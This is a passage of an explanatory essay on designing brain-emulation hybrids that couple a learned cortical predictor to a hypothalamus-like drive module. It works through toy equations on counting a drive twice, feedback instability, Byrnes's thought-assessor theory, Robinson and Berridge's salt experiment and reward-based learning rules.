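If every recording comes from someone with a drive of exactly 2, the last term is always 0.6. The equation next *c* = 0.9*c* + 0.6 then fits the data perfectly, but the data don't show where the 0.6 comes from. It could come from a drive of 2 with a weight of 0.3, from a fixed property of the cortex with a weight of zero for the drive, or from a fixed 1.2 that the drive reduces with a weight of −0.3. All three give identical predictions for these recordings, however many hours there are, but different predictions for what happens after a drink. Unlike the push in García Alanis and colleagues' toy system, which was always zero, this constant drive also leaves its effect inside the predictor.

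Comparing thirsty and sated recordings helps estimate *B*, but the difference between them also includes effects that build up over time. In the example, raising the drive by 1 adds 0.3 to *c* at the first step. Most of that increase carries over to the next step, when the drive adds another 0.3, and the total increase eventually settles at 3. Using this final difference as the weight would make the drive ten times too strong. The State mode is a lasting difference of this kind, so it can suggest which neurons thirst affects, but the weights have to come from a model of how activity changes over time.

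*BRAID* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2025) presents a method for fitting such models. It uses nearly the same equation, with an added term for unmeasured inputs. One network estimates the current state from recorded activity, and another carries that state forward using only the measured inputs. Training both to forecast several steps ahead helps separate the brain region's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs. On recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, the method forecast activity and movement better when its inputs included what the monkey saw. Those inputs were external, but a measurement of thirst could enter the equation in the same place.

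### Counting the same drive twice

The predictor in the earlier example learned next *c* = 0.9*c* + 0.6 from people with a constant drive of 2. If designers somehow knew the correct weight, 0.3, and added a drive module, the hybrid would count the effect of that drive twice, because the predictor's 0.6 term already includes it.

| Drive module's output | Level at which the real cortex settles | Level at which the hybrid settles |
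|---|---|---|
| 0 (sated) | 0 | 6 |
| 2 (usual thirst) | 6 | 12 |
| 4 (very thirsty) | 12 | 18 |

With its drive at zero, the hybrid's cortex behaves as if it still had its usual thirst, and with its drive at 2, it behaves like the cortex of someone twice as thirsty. In this example, the designers can correct this exactly by subtracting the subjects' average drive, so that the module adds 0.3(*d* − 2) instead of 0.3*d*.

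Subtracting an average won't be enough if the predictor has learned to infer the drive, because its estimate changes from moment to moment. Allen and colleagues could tell whether a mouse was thirsty from about a second of baseline activity in many brain regions. A network that forecasts from recent activity could therefore detect thirst without receiving a measurement of it, and then predict that activity typical of thirst will continue. After a drink, the drive module might indicate that the need had gone while the predictor continued to generate thirsty activity. Similar disagreements may occur in real brains, since activity in some regions still appeared sated while Allen and colleagues were stimulating thirst. Those mice drank anyway, but nothing ensures that a hybrid would resolve the conflict sensibly.

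The simulated zebrafish in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* shows why training encourages this. When the researchers set the sensory input to zero in the true equations of the fish's circuit, the equations predicted activity worse than a crude forecast that recent average activity would persist. The true circuit goes quiet without input, but the recorded activity continued because the fish was still watching moving stripes. With the input restored, the true equations were almost perfectly accurate. A modeller who left out the input and chose the most accurate model would have rejected the correct circuit. Similarly, a predictor trained without a measurement of thirst can score better by treating thirst as something the cortex sustains by itself.

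The most direct remedy is to record the same subjects at several levels of need and give the predictor the measured level as an input during training. The predictor is then less likely to absorb the drive's effect into *f*, and training can estimate *B* at the same time. Work on thirst could start with Stanford University's *Brain-wide Thirst Data*, which contains the firing rates from Allen and colleagues' experiment in 10-millisecond steps, along with each neuron's region and the mice's behaviour.

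In those sessions, mice were always thirsty first and sated later, so the effects of tiredness or the passage of time could be mistaken for those of satiety. The sessions with stimulation help separate these effects, because thirst returned late in the session. In people, researchers could scan each participant on several days, after either drinking freely or going a few hours without water, in random order. This would be easy for mild thirst or hunger, much harder for loneliness, and unethical for severe fear or pain.

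Designers would also have to decide what to measure. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* reports that one group of hypothalamic neurons tracks how much food an animal needs, and another tracks its motivation to get it. The two can differ, as when an animal is about to eat but hasn't yet absorbed anything. Richman and colleagues measured thirst by how much water a mouse went on to drink before it stopped. That is reasonable for analysing a finished experiment, but a running hybrid can't use this measure because it depends on future drinking.

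Artificial stimulation avoids some of these problems but can exaggerate a drive. When Mamaligas and colleagues activated hunger neurons in well-fed mice, dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the food tone than in mice that had fasted overnight. Weights fitted only to such experiments could make the effects of hunger stronger in a hybrid model than in any normal animal. It would be safer to use stimulation to establish cause and effect, and natural hunger to set the size of the effect.

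### Stable modules, unstable hybrid

Even with correct weights from the drives to the cortex, the hybrid could behave badly, because signals also travel back, so a change in the cortex caused by a drive can then alter that drive. Razenberg, de Greef and colleagues (2026) found in *Integration of cortical inputs in the lateral hypothalamus* that, in the brain, the medial prefrontal cortex is the strongest cortical source of input to the lateral hypothalamus.

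A small example shows how this can go wrong. Let *c* be the strength of thoughts about water and *d* the strength of thirst, both measured from their normal levels:

next *c* = 0.9*c* + 0.3*d*

next *d* = 0.8*d* + 0.2*c*

Without the connections, both parts are stable. Thoughts about water fade by 10% per step and thirst fades by 20%, so any disturbance disappears. With the connections, each strengthens the other. If *c* is 3 and *d* is 2, the next values are 3.3 and 2.2. Both grow by 10% at every step, so after 50 steps they are about 117 times as large as at the start.

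The general behaviour follows from the table of weights:

*M* = [0.9  0.3; 0.2  0.8]

The semicolon separates the two rows. The eigenvalues of *M* are the factors by which its basic patterns of activity grow or shrink at each step. They are the solutions of

(0.9 − λ)(0.8 − λ) − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0

which are λ = 1.1 and λ = 0.6. One pattern shrinks to 60% of its size at each step, but the other grows by 10%, and a single eigenvalue above 1 is enough for the system to grow without limit.

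Designers could easily miss the problem in a short test. If *c* starts at 1 and *d* at 0, *c* falls to 0.87 over the first two steps and doesn't pass 1 until the sixth. It then reaches about 4 after 20 steps and about 70 after 50. Designers who compared the hybrid with a second or two of recorded activity might see a good match and conclude that it was stable.

Two parts like these form a stable system only if the product of their connecting weights is less than the product of their fade rates. Here the weights multiply to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which exceeds the limit of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The limit is lower for drives that fade slowly. The slowest variable in the aggression model from Nair and colleagues fades by only about 1% per second. If *d* faded that slowly and each step lasted a second, the limit would fall to about 0.001. An emulated drive module that correctly copied such long-lasting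 moods would leave much less room for error in its connections.

Real thirst leads to drinking, which lowers the drive, but this example has no such feedback. Real neurons also have maximum firing rates. Designers could give the hybrid a similar limit, but an unstable drive might then rise to its maximum and stay there, which would be bad for anything that was supposed to become satisfied. Razenberg and colleagues found that inputs from the prefrontal and insular cortex can have a greater combined effect on the lateral hypothalamus than the sum of their separate effects. A hybrid that copied this property might be stable at low activity but become unstable when both areas were active.

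### Joint or separate training

Training the modules separately is more practical because the cortical and hypothalamic recordings can come from different experiments, and designers can test or replace one module without retraining the other. Branwen's modular design depends on such replacements. But each replacement could change the feedback between the modules, even if the new module is more accurate than the old one.

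Even a small error in one weight can make disturbances grow instead of fade. Suppose the true weight from drive to cortex is 0.09 and the other numbers stay the same. The product of the connections is then 0.018, just under the limit of 0.02, so disturbances slowly fade. If separate training gives a weight of 0.12 instead, the product is 0.024 and disturbances grow by about 1.3% per step. Training usually optimizes predictions of the next step, which this error would hardly affect.

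*Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* (2017) describes an older case of replacing living tissue with a separately fitted model. Researchers connected part of a lamprey's nervous system to a small mobile robot and worked out equations for how the tissue turned inputs into outputs. Hardware that followed the equations could then replace the tissue. However, such equations may fit only the conditions in which researchers tested the tissue. A drive module fitted to calm, well-fed animals might therefore be inaccurate if a predictor kept sending it unusual signals.

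Joint training runs the modules together and adjusts both, along with their connections, to match recordings of the whole system. Long runs expose runaway feedback, which training can then penalise. Park and colleagues favour modelling the brain's systems jointly, noting that some states exist only because of the coupling. Arousal, for instance, arises from loops between the brainstem and the cortex. They recommend mixing open-loop training, in which a model receives recorded signals, with closed-loop training, in which its output affects what it receives next. They still consider data from isolated regions useful as constraints on the joint model.

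Joint training works best with recordings of the cortex and the deep brain in the same animals while their needs change, but such recordings are scarce, especially in humans. Joint training can also blur the division between the modules. If they are trained only to match the recordings, the predictor may come to perform some of the drive module's functions, or the variable labelled "thirst" may come to carry information about something else. Either would make even a hand-built drive module hard to interpret.

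A compromise would be to train the modules separately, freeze the rules of the drive module, and then train the connections and a small part of the predictor together. The data for this last stage should include changes in need, and the tests should include long runs in which the hybrid's thirst rises, it drinks, and its thirst subsides. Freezing the rules would keep the drive module easy to interpret, while the joint training could let the predictor unlearn the drives it had absorbed. This approach would also require far less joint data than training everything together from the start, although how much less is unknown.

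## How learned concepts would reach the drives

Thirst is an easy case for the signals from the predictor back to the drive module, because the body measures its own water. Shame is much harder, because it can depend on concepts the person has learned. Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who makes a mistake in front of another scientist whose work they admire. The shame comes largely from the steering subsystem, which responds with a negative reward, but nothing in the hypothalamus or brainstem represents a scientist or admiration for their work. The cortex stores those concepts in patterns of neurons that the genome doesn't specify and that differ between people.

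Asterisk treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how symbols become connected to the things they stand for. Knowing what each cortical area does wouldn't solve it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes compares hearing from a friend that Xiu finds you cute with hearing that Fang does. Both statements report someone's opinion, so they probably activate much the same areas, but they can produce very different feelings. The average activity of a few named regions is the easiest thing to take from TRIBE v2, but a drive module that read only that would probably miss the difference.

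### Learning to predict a reaction

Byrnes's answer is the thought assessor, a small learned circuit that receives activity from the cortex and predicts one innate reaction. There might be hundreds or thousands of them, including one for goosebumps, one for crying and one for how good or bad a thought is overall. Each assessor also receives a teaching signal from the steering subsystem, which reports whether the reaction really happened. In its simplest form, an assessor would work like this:

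*p* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

change in *w*ᵢ = α(*s* − *p*)*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the activity of cortical neuron *i*, *w*ᵢ is the strength of its connection to the assessor, *p* is the predicted strength of the reaction, *s* is its actual strength, and α sets the speed of learning. The genome has fixed the meaning of the connection that carries the prediction to the hypothalamus, so the hypothalamus can treat any signal from the laughter assessor as being about laughter without decoding what the cortical neurons represent.

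Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. *A Theory of Laughter* explains it as a play signal, like a dog's play bow, that keeps practice fights from turning into real ones. Byrnes proposes that a group of neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem triggers laughter when it receives some evidence of danger, stronger evidence of safety, and evidence that other people are involved. An assessor could then extend the reaction to new situations.

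1. A parent tickles a baby. The unexpected touch on a vulnerable spot is slight evidence of danger, the familiar parent is stronger evidence of safety, and the baby laughs without having learned to.
2. The steering subsystem signals to the laughter assessor that laughter has occurred. The assessor strengthens its connections from the cortical neurons that were active, such as those that respond to wiggling fingers.
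3. Over many episodes, the neurons that help to predict laughter keep their connections, and the others lose theirs.
4. The child sees wiggling fingers from across the room. The assessor predicts laughter, and its output can set off the reaction before anyone touches the child.

Later the child learns about teasing, taboos and embarrassment, and the assessors learn which of these thoughts are associated with mild danger or with safety. An adult can then laugh at a remark that threatens only someone's dignity.

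According to the theory, people can't tickle themselves because a touch they expect doesn't startle them, and tickling stops being fun when the evidence of danger outweighs the evidence of safety. Byrnes concedes that readers could fairly call the theory unfalsifiable, since it can explain away awkward cases by appealing to other signals such as anger. According to Asterisk, researchers have found the circuits by tickling rats, but *A Theory of Laughter* cannot identify the neurons and suggests that nobody has studied them yet.

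An assessor can easily learn the wrong association. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when their brainstem detects a spider and produces a fear reaction of strength 1. One cortical neuron represents the spider and another represents Swift. Both have an activity of 1, and their connections to the assessor start at zero. With α = 0.5, a single update raises each connection to 0.5. Together they now predict the reaction perfectly, so learning stops, and thinking about Swift alone will trigger half the fear.

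Byrnes uses the same example and proposes involuntary attention as the remedy. The brainstem turns the eyes towards the spider and forces the cortex to think about it, which ends the daydream. The assessor learns only while attention is on what the eyes are seeing. The singer's neuron is then silent during learning, and the spider's connection rises through 0.5 and 0.75 towards 1. To copy this remedy, a hybrid would need its drive module to control what the predictor attends to, as well as how thirsty or frightened it is. None of the cortical predictors described earlier has a control for switching between seeing and imagining.

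### Evidence for thought assessors

Asterisk's best animal evidence comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a potential mate. Because the reward depends on a song that the bird had to learn, a fixed circuit can't be calculating it alone. That fits Byrnes's theory, but it doesn't show that the bird's song evaluator learned by predicting an innate reaction.

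Fruit flies provide evidence for another part of the theory, the many separate teaching signals. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which signals to a different part of the fly's learning region. Evidence from primates is much more limited. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that received juice or banana. Some neurons responded more to pictures that predicted banana, and others to pictures that predicted juice. Signals for different rewards could therefore train different assessors, but 19 neurons are too few for firm conclusions.

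Byrnes's theory also depends on the disputed premise that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes lists the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among the premise's supporters, and expects Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists to reject it because they believe the cortex contains innate modules. If they are right, some social concepts might develop in predictable places, and the genome could connect them to drives directly. But that would hardly help with a concept like "colleague", which is too recent for evolution to have built in.

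### Innate detectors

An assessor can't learn until something sets off the reaction it is supposed to predict. In Byrnes's theory, the first triggers come from innate detectors in the brainstem. The superior colliculus handles sights, the inferior colliculus handles sounds, and part of the medulla handles tastes. These detectors are crude, so a spider detector that responds to simple patterns of shape and movement may react to a centipede and miss a venomous spider sitting still.

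A crude detector can still train a precise concept. Within a day of hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a large object nearby, which is nearly always its mother. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* suggests that a rough detector for mother-like objects trains an assessor between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and that the assessor then stops learning, by which time it recognises one particular goose. If the mother is absent, the same process may lead the gosling to follow a boot or a box.

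Detectors can also build on one another. Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant starts with a simple cue for one object moving another. The object causing the movement is often a hand, so the infant can use the cue to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the infant can then use hands and an innate face detector to learn to tell where someone is looking.

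A hybrid without innate detectors could still learn about thirst, because its simulated body would signal when a drink restored its water. Social drives have no such sensor. The predictor might learn an excellent concept of a friend from adult recordings, but no event would train an assessor to treat that concept as important. Designers could replace some of the detectors with ordinary software that recognises faces and voices more accurately than the superior colliculus does, but they would still have to decide what each detection should trigger. Byrnes suspects that people have innate detectors for eye contact and for someone turning to face them, which would be useful for shame, but nobody has a complete list of human detectors.

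### The salt test

An experiment on rats provides a clear test of whether a return path carries the right information. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) worked with 12 rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever slid out of the wall as a sound played, and a tube then delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats found the water disgusting and soon learned to turn away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, which they liked, and a third by nothing.

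After at least 50 pairings of each kind, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the salt lever without delivering any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, although they had always found that much salt unpleasant. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. A few days later, once their sodium had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, though they still hadn't tasted the salty water again.

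A system that stores one value for each cue can't do this. Suppose that in the earlier example of homeostatic reward, with 10 units of salt and a sodium set point of 100, a hybrid learned about the lever while its sodium was normal.

| Sodium when the lever appears | Reward if the salt arrived | Value stored for the lever | Value calculated from the predicted salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, after training | −100 | −100 | −100 |
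| 60, for the first time | 700 | −100 | 700 |
| 100 again | −100 | −100 | −100 |

The drive module would reward the salt correctly once the system tasted it, but the stored value would keep the system away from the lever. Repeatedly presenting the lever without salt would only move that value towards zero, never above it. If the system corrected a fifth of its error each time, the value would rise from −100 to −80 and then −64. The rats changed their behaviour before any such learning could occur.

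The last column of the table works because the return path predicts what will enter the body, and leaves the drive module to judge it by the body's current state. Millidge and colleagues' model has the same advantage. It learns a separate value for each kind of reward and combines them according to present needs:

*V*(*x*) = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*V*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *V*ᵢ(*x*) is the predicted amount of reward *i*, such as salt or sugar, after cue *x*, and *m*ᵢ is the current motivation for that reward. If the lever predicts 10 units of salt, changing *m* for salt from −10 to 70 immediately changes the lever's value from −100 to 700. In simulations, this model reproduced the rats' reversal, but a standard model with one stored value did not.

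Millidge and colleagues had to give their model a separate salt value in advance. Rats could have evolved one, but a designer would have to anticipate every need that might matter later. If an assessor predicted only how good or bad a thought was overall, the hybrid would fail the salt test, even if its drive module handled salt well.

Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which adds log κ to the learned value of a cue. κ is 1 in the state the animal trained in, which leaves the learned value unchanged, and κ grows when the animal needs salt. The formula alone doesn't explain why only one lever became attractive. If κ applied to every cue, the lever that predicted nothing should have become attractive too. The rats must also have remembered that the other lever predicted a salty taste, and Robinson and Berridge agree that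 their explanation requires a memory of the taste.

Part of the reversal probably happens below the cortex. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that the taste of salt lowered dopamine neurons' activity below its usual level when rats had enough sodium, but excited the neurons more than sugar did when the rats were deficient. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models this kind of response with a drive function like Keramati and Gutkin's. A good drive module might therefore handle the taste, but the lever also requires connecting the taste to something learned.

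Robinson and Berridge measured brain activity in a separate group of rats by looking for Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. When the rats saw the lever while short of salt, Fos increased most in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, by up to 1,700%. The increase was greatest in the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens, where Byrnes suspects some thought assessors are. Fos doesn't reveal what those neurons were calculating, but the hybrid would lack a striatum and will probably need something to replace them.

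Animals don't always revalue things this quickly. In some earlier experiments, rats that had learned to obtain salt through their own actions didn't work harder for it when they first became short of salt, until they had tasted it again. Robinson and Berridge think a distinctive cue makes the difference. Byrnes has also struggled with these results. He now warns that his earlier essay on the experiment, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, has "lots of mistakes and confusions", and directs readers to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*.

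The test is fairly simple to repeat with a hybrid. Designers would pair a cue with salt while the simulated body had enough sodium, then lower its sodium for the first time and present the cue without salt. The hybrid should approach the cue at once, respond to a neutral cue as before, and stop approaching the salt cue when its sodium recovers. A predictor trained on people might pass by reasoning that bodies need salt, so designers should repeat the test with an invented nutrient no participant could have heard of.

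### Fitting the return path to an adult cortex

A child's assessors and cortex develop together, but the hybrid's predictor would start with an adult's concepts and no assessors. There are at least three ways to add assessors.

The first method is to let new assessors learn from the drive module's innate reactions, as a child's would. The predictor could stay frozen while the assessors' connections changed. It needs no brain recordings beyond those used to train the predictor, but it does need working innate detectors, a body, and a world varied enough to separate things that usually occur together. A few hundred virtual drinks might be enough for thirst, while for shame the hybrid might need something like years of life among people.

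The hybrid's mistakes would resemble the gosling's. If the same technician were present whenever its simulated needs were met, an assessor might attach affection to that technician, to white coats or to the sound of the laboratory door. The assessors would do nothing useful at first, so the hybrid would have an adult's abilities and a newborn's social reactions. In Byrnes's account, a stranger frightens a child at first, but if the stranger plays and nothing bad happens, the brainstem eventually signals safety and the assessors learn to predict that signal. The hybrid would need similar corrections through repeated, safe contact with unfamiliar people.

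Alternatively, designers could record the cortex and deeper structures of the same person simultaneously, and fit a model that predicts the deep activity from the cortical activity. The hybrid would then inherit connections the person had learned over a lifetime. Byrnes's best guess is that most of the relevant assessors are in the amygdala, the lateral septum and the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens, so the recordings would have to cover those areas as well as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The person would also have to feel real embarrassment, affection and anger while being recorded, in many different settings. A model fitted to one person's recordings might not work with another person's cortex, because the two people would store the same concept in different patterns.

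Current data fall well short of showing how learned concepts reach the drives. The mice in *BrainWideBench* only turned a wheel for water. TRIBE v2 predicts activity least accurately beneath the cortex, and functional MRI is too slow to show whether a thought came before or after a reaction.

That order matters because reactions also change the cortex. Once someone feels ashamed, the shame causes cortical activity that predicts shame extremely well. A model fitted to simultaneous recordings might rely on that activity instead of the cortical response to the colleague who caused the shame. In a hybrid, such a model would detect shame only after it had begun, and might then prolong it. Designers could reduce this risk by predicting each reaction only from cortical activity that came before it, which requires recordings fast enough to separate the two.

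The third method is to train a decoder. Designers would show the predictor many scenes, label the ones that contain an admired colleague, and train a second model, the decoder, to recognise that concept from the predictor's internal activity. They would then connect the decoder's output to a drive. This needs only labelled examples and access to the predictor, so it is probably the easiest method to try now.

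A decoder trained on labelled examples can also easily attach a drive to the wrong thing. If most of the labelled colleagues wore lab coats, the decoder might detect lab coats instead. It might also respond in the same way to meeting a colleague, remembering one and reading about one in a novel, although these shouldn't all cause the same shame. The designers would still have to choose how much shame each detection should produce, whereas the second method would measure it. In TRIBE v2, the decoder might find an AI model's concept rather than a person's, because the clearest representation of "colleague" could be in one of the AI models that process its films.

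*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* gives four reasons to be cautious about reading concepts out of a learned model, and they also apply to decoders. Some concepts may be impossible to describe, such as the habits that make a salesperson charming. There may be millions of concepts to check. Concepts change as the model learns, and a company that pauses to recheck them may fall behind one that doesn't. Freezing the predictor would keep its concepts from changing, but it would also prevent it from learning new ones.

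The best method probably depends on the drive. Relearning seems best for thirst, because the body supplies clear and frequent feedback. For social drives, designers could start with decoders and let innate reactions correct them, since copying a person's assessors would require recordings that nobody has. Designers should test any method on cases where the usual associations fail, such as a colleague in a swimsuit or a stranger in a lab coat.

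### From assessors to compassion and shame

Byrnes uses thought assessors to explain how people come to care about one another's feelings. Suppose you notice someone called Zoe. Innate detectors respond to her face or voice and activate a signal in your steering subsystem that roughly means "thinking of a person". For a fraction of a second, this signal draws your attention away from the state of your own body. The part of your cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever feeling fits your other thoughts, which are about Zoe. If she seems miserable, that part of your cortex briefly represents misery.

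An assessor that learned from your own misery now responds to Zoe's. The steering subsystem can distinguish her misery from yours because the "thinking of a person" signal is on. Yoshida and Man's agents similarly read a partner's expressions with a decoder trained on their own. A separate assessor, which learns from what you see, predicts how Zoe will affect you. If she is a tyrannical boss, it can raise your heart rate while the first assessor indicates that she feels calm.

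Byrnes then adds two more signals. One represents whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and the other is physical arousal, which reflects how important the encounter feels. Leaving out the details, the resulting reward is

reward = *F* × *A* × *P*

where *F* is positive for friends and negative for enemies, *A* is arousal, and *P* is how pleased the other person seems. If *A* is 2 and *P* is −0.5, a friend's unhappiness gives a reward of −1, which is a reason to help. An enemy's unhappiness gives +1. The same circuit would therefore produce compassion and spite.

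The circuit could also make people want admiration. It responds strongly to eye contact, and someone who has just looked you in the eye is probably thinking about you, so you would learn to want them to be pleased with you in particular. This would explain the scientist's shame. When the admired colleague looks up, the encounter feels important, and the colleague's displeasure produces a strongly negative reward. Assessors learn from the episode, and later the scientist can feel ashamed just by imagining that look.

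We don't yet know how much of this account is true. Byrnes calls the background theory "rock-solid in my mind" but considers the specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. Byrnes can only guess where the "thinking of a person" signal is, and doesn't know which neurons distinguish friends from enemies. Part of the case in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* is that Byrnes can't think of another way to build most social instincts, which is weak evidence about a brain that nobody fully understands. Byrnes also used to think that people want admiration most from those they admire, but now thinks they want it most from those whose opinions feel most important.

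Rat experiments are suggestive but allow simpler explanations. Rats will free a trapped companion if they are friendly with it, and will choose a path that benefits another rat. Byrnes points out that they might simply find a happy squeak rewarding, without representing the other rat's feelings. Byrnes also predicts that people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but hasn't checked this. The latest preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (May 2026), still describes the theory as a sketch. A more direct test would be to find the brainstem's face detector and trace where its signals go.

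If Byrnes is right, a hybrid's predictor would have to do more than recognise faces and understand conversation. It would have to represent bodily feelings and be able to disconnect them briefly from the hybrid's own simulated body, which no existing predictor can do. An accurate copy of the circuit would also include the negative values of *F*, so a hybrid that cared about its friends could enjoy the suffering of anyone it came to regard as an enemy.

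## How reward would change the model and produce action

Thought assessors could learn even if the predictor's weights stayed frozen, so a hybrid might learn to fear a particular dog. It couldn't learn a language or become a better cook, because those require changing the predictor, and nothing in a predictor specifies how reward should change it. The interface equation has a term for current drives but none for reward, and the forecasting function *f* does not change.

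Suppose a thirsty hybrid explores an unfamiliar building, finds a water fountain behind a blue door and gets a reward for drinking. The predictor's activity may carry a trace of the blue door for a while. Once that activity fades, the predictor keeps no record of the episode, and the hybrid has to search the building again the next day.

Recording people while they learn wouldn't solve this, according to Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). Byrnes imagines a network trained to imitate an AI as it improves at the Atari game Breakout over a million training steps. The AI improves because its weights keep changing. The imitator, once its weights are frozen, would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes using only its temporary activations. Byrnes accepts that networks can imitate a few steps of learning this way, but expects them to fail at imitating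 years of it.

Commenters replied that a language model can write notes to itself and read them later. Byrnes answered that notes on a truly new subject are useless to a reader who has to make sense of them from scratch every time. The disagreement is unresolved. A hybrid with hands could at least keep notes, which might be enough to record where a fountain is but would help much less with learning to cook.

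### A rule for learning from reward

The usual biological answer is a three-factor plasticity rule, which combines the activity of the sending neuron, the activity of the receiving neuron and a signal about reward. A simple version is

δ = *r* − *r̄*

change in *w* = η × δ × *e*

Here *r* is the reward, *r̄* is the expected reward, and δ is the reward prediction error. The learning rate η sets the size of each change, and *w* is the strength of one connection. The eligibility trace *e* is a temporary record of that connection's recent activity.

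Suppose the hybrid's expected reward for opening the blue door is 0.2, but the drink behind it gives a reward of 1. The prediction error is 0.8. If η is 0.1 and a connection that contributed to choosing the door has a trace of 0.5, that connection strengthens by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. Connections with no trace stay the same. If the expected reward then moves a quarter of the way towards the actual one, it becomes 0.4, and a second identical drink strengthens the connection by only 0.03. The same update raises the expected reward to 0.55, so if the fountain is dry on the third visit, the error is −0.55 and the connection weakens by about 0.03.

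The rule works only if the trace marks the right connections, and a connection can be busy without having contributed to the choice. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *Noise-based reward-modulated learning*, use random noise to tell the difference. They add a little noise to each neuron and measure how much this changes the probability of the action the network chose. For one connection, the trace is

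*e* = Σ ρ(*t*) × *x*(*t*) × ξ(*t*) / |ξ(*t*)|²

where *x* is the sending neuron's activity, ξ is the noise added to the receiving neuron, |ξ|² is the squared size of the noise across that neuron's layer, and ρ is the change in the logarithm of the action's probability. The sum runs over every moment since the last reward. If extra activity in a neuron made an action likelier, and the action turned out better than expected, the active connections into that neuron strengthen.

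García Fernández and colleagues tested the rule on three small control problems: moving to a target on a ring, swinging a two-jointed arm up to a set height, and balancing a pole on a cart. In the last two, reward came only at the end of each attempt. The networks eventually performed about as well as networks trained with backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight affects the outcome. An older biological rule, which lacked ρ, did far worse, especially in networks with two or three hidden layers.

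The new rule learned more slowly than backpropagation. The researchers expect longer delays before reward to slow it further, because irrelevant noise builds up in the trace. The results are averages over only five runs. The networks started with no knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how such a rule would change a predictor that already contained an adult's habits.

### What each kind of learning keeps of the person

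The simplest choice is to leave the weights frozen. The hybrid would then keep whatever the predictor had captured of the recorded person, regardless of reward, but it could not change as that person could.

People interested in brain emulation have debated whether a copy like that would be useful. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the researcher davidad argues that people react too fast for chemicals to diffuse much further than the gap between two neurons. He concludes that the rest of the processing must be electrical, so a copy could leave out slow processes such as gene regulation. A commenter objected that most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes and may depend on changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. Davidad agreed that uploads made with current knowledge probably couldn't learn or form memories.

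One commenter then proposed testing a copy of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist made just before the exam. The copy might well match the original's performance. But another commenter pointed out that the medallist had figured most things out during months of study, and doubted that a copy unable to master new subjects would add much to what language models could do. That reply is stronger now, because language models with frozen weights can also solve Olympiad problems.

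Davidad thought frozen copies might still help if people can break difficult problems into many short pieces. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also allows that an emulation of the brain's electrical structure alone might be useful and fairly easy to make. A frozen hybrid could perhaps give a particular person's first reaction to a plan, but it couldn't get to know a new colleague over a month.

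A plasticity rule copied from the brain could also preserve the way the person learns. The best demonstration so far is in a simulated fruit fly. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) ran a wiring diagram of 172,433 neurons inside a virtual body. A punishment signal then weakened certain connections in the mushroom body, as dopamine does when a real fly learns to avoid a smell. Before training, every fly walked to the source of the odour. After six training episodes, none of the 20 reached it, and they turned away instead.

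However, the flies also learned to avoid the odour when the researchers gave the punishment alone. About two-thirds of the neurons that should have represented the odour were active all the time, so the plasticity rule weakened their connections whether or not the odour was present. The researchers then reduced the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength, which quietened most of this activity. After this change, only the flies that experienced the odour and punishment together learned to avoid the odour. The plasticity rule was the same throughout, so the false learning came from the activity it acted on. In a hybrid, errors in the predictor could corrupt learning in the same way.

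Minnick and colleagues also triggered the punishment themselves instead of having the simulated dopamine neurons do it. Their eligibility trace fades with a time constant of 200 milliseconds, so less than 1% remains after a second. A hybrid that had to walk to the kitchen for its reward would need a much longer trace, or a series of smaller rewards along the way.

Standard reinforcement learning doesn't require knowing the brain's learning rule. It replaces the eligibility trace with a gradient, calculated by backpropagation, that measures how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the chosen action. Engineers have used it to train very large networks, and it can also train networks whose wiring is copied from a brain. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds a fly's wiring diagram into a controller for its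 body. Minnick and colleagues report that this controller learns by reinforcement.

Gradient training is probably the easiest way to make a hybrid competent, but also the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the hybrid is a copy of someone. It would change the hybrid in whatever way earned more reward, even if the recorded person would never have changed like that. If sulking got the hybrid a drink sooner, training would make it sulk more, even if the person was cheerful. The starting weights would still come from that person, so a little training might leave most of their character intact, but a lot could replace it. Designers could penalise the hybrid for moving too far from the original predictor, but that would also discourage the changes a real person goes through.

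### When the update rule is slightly wrong

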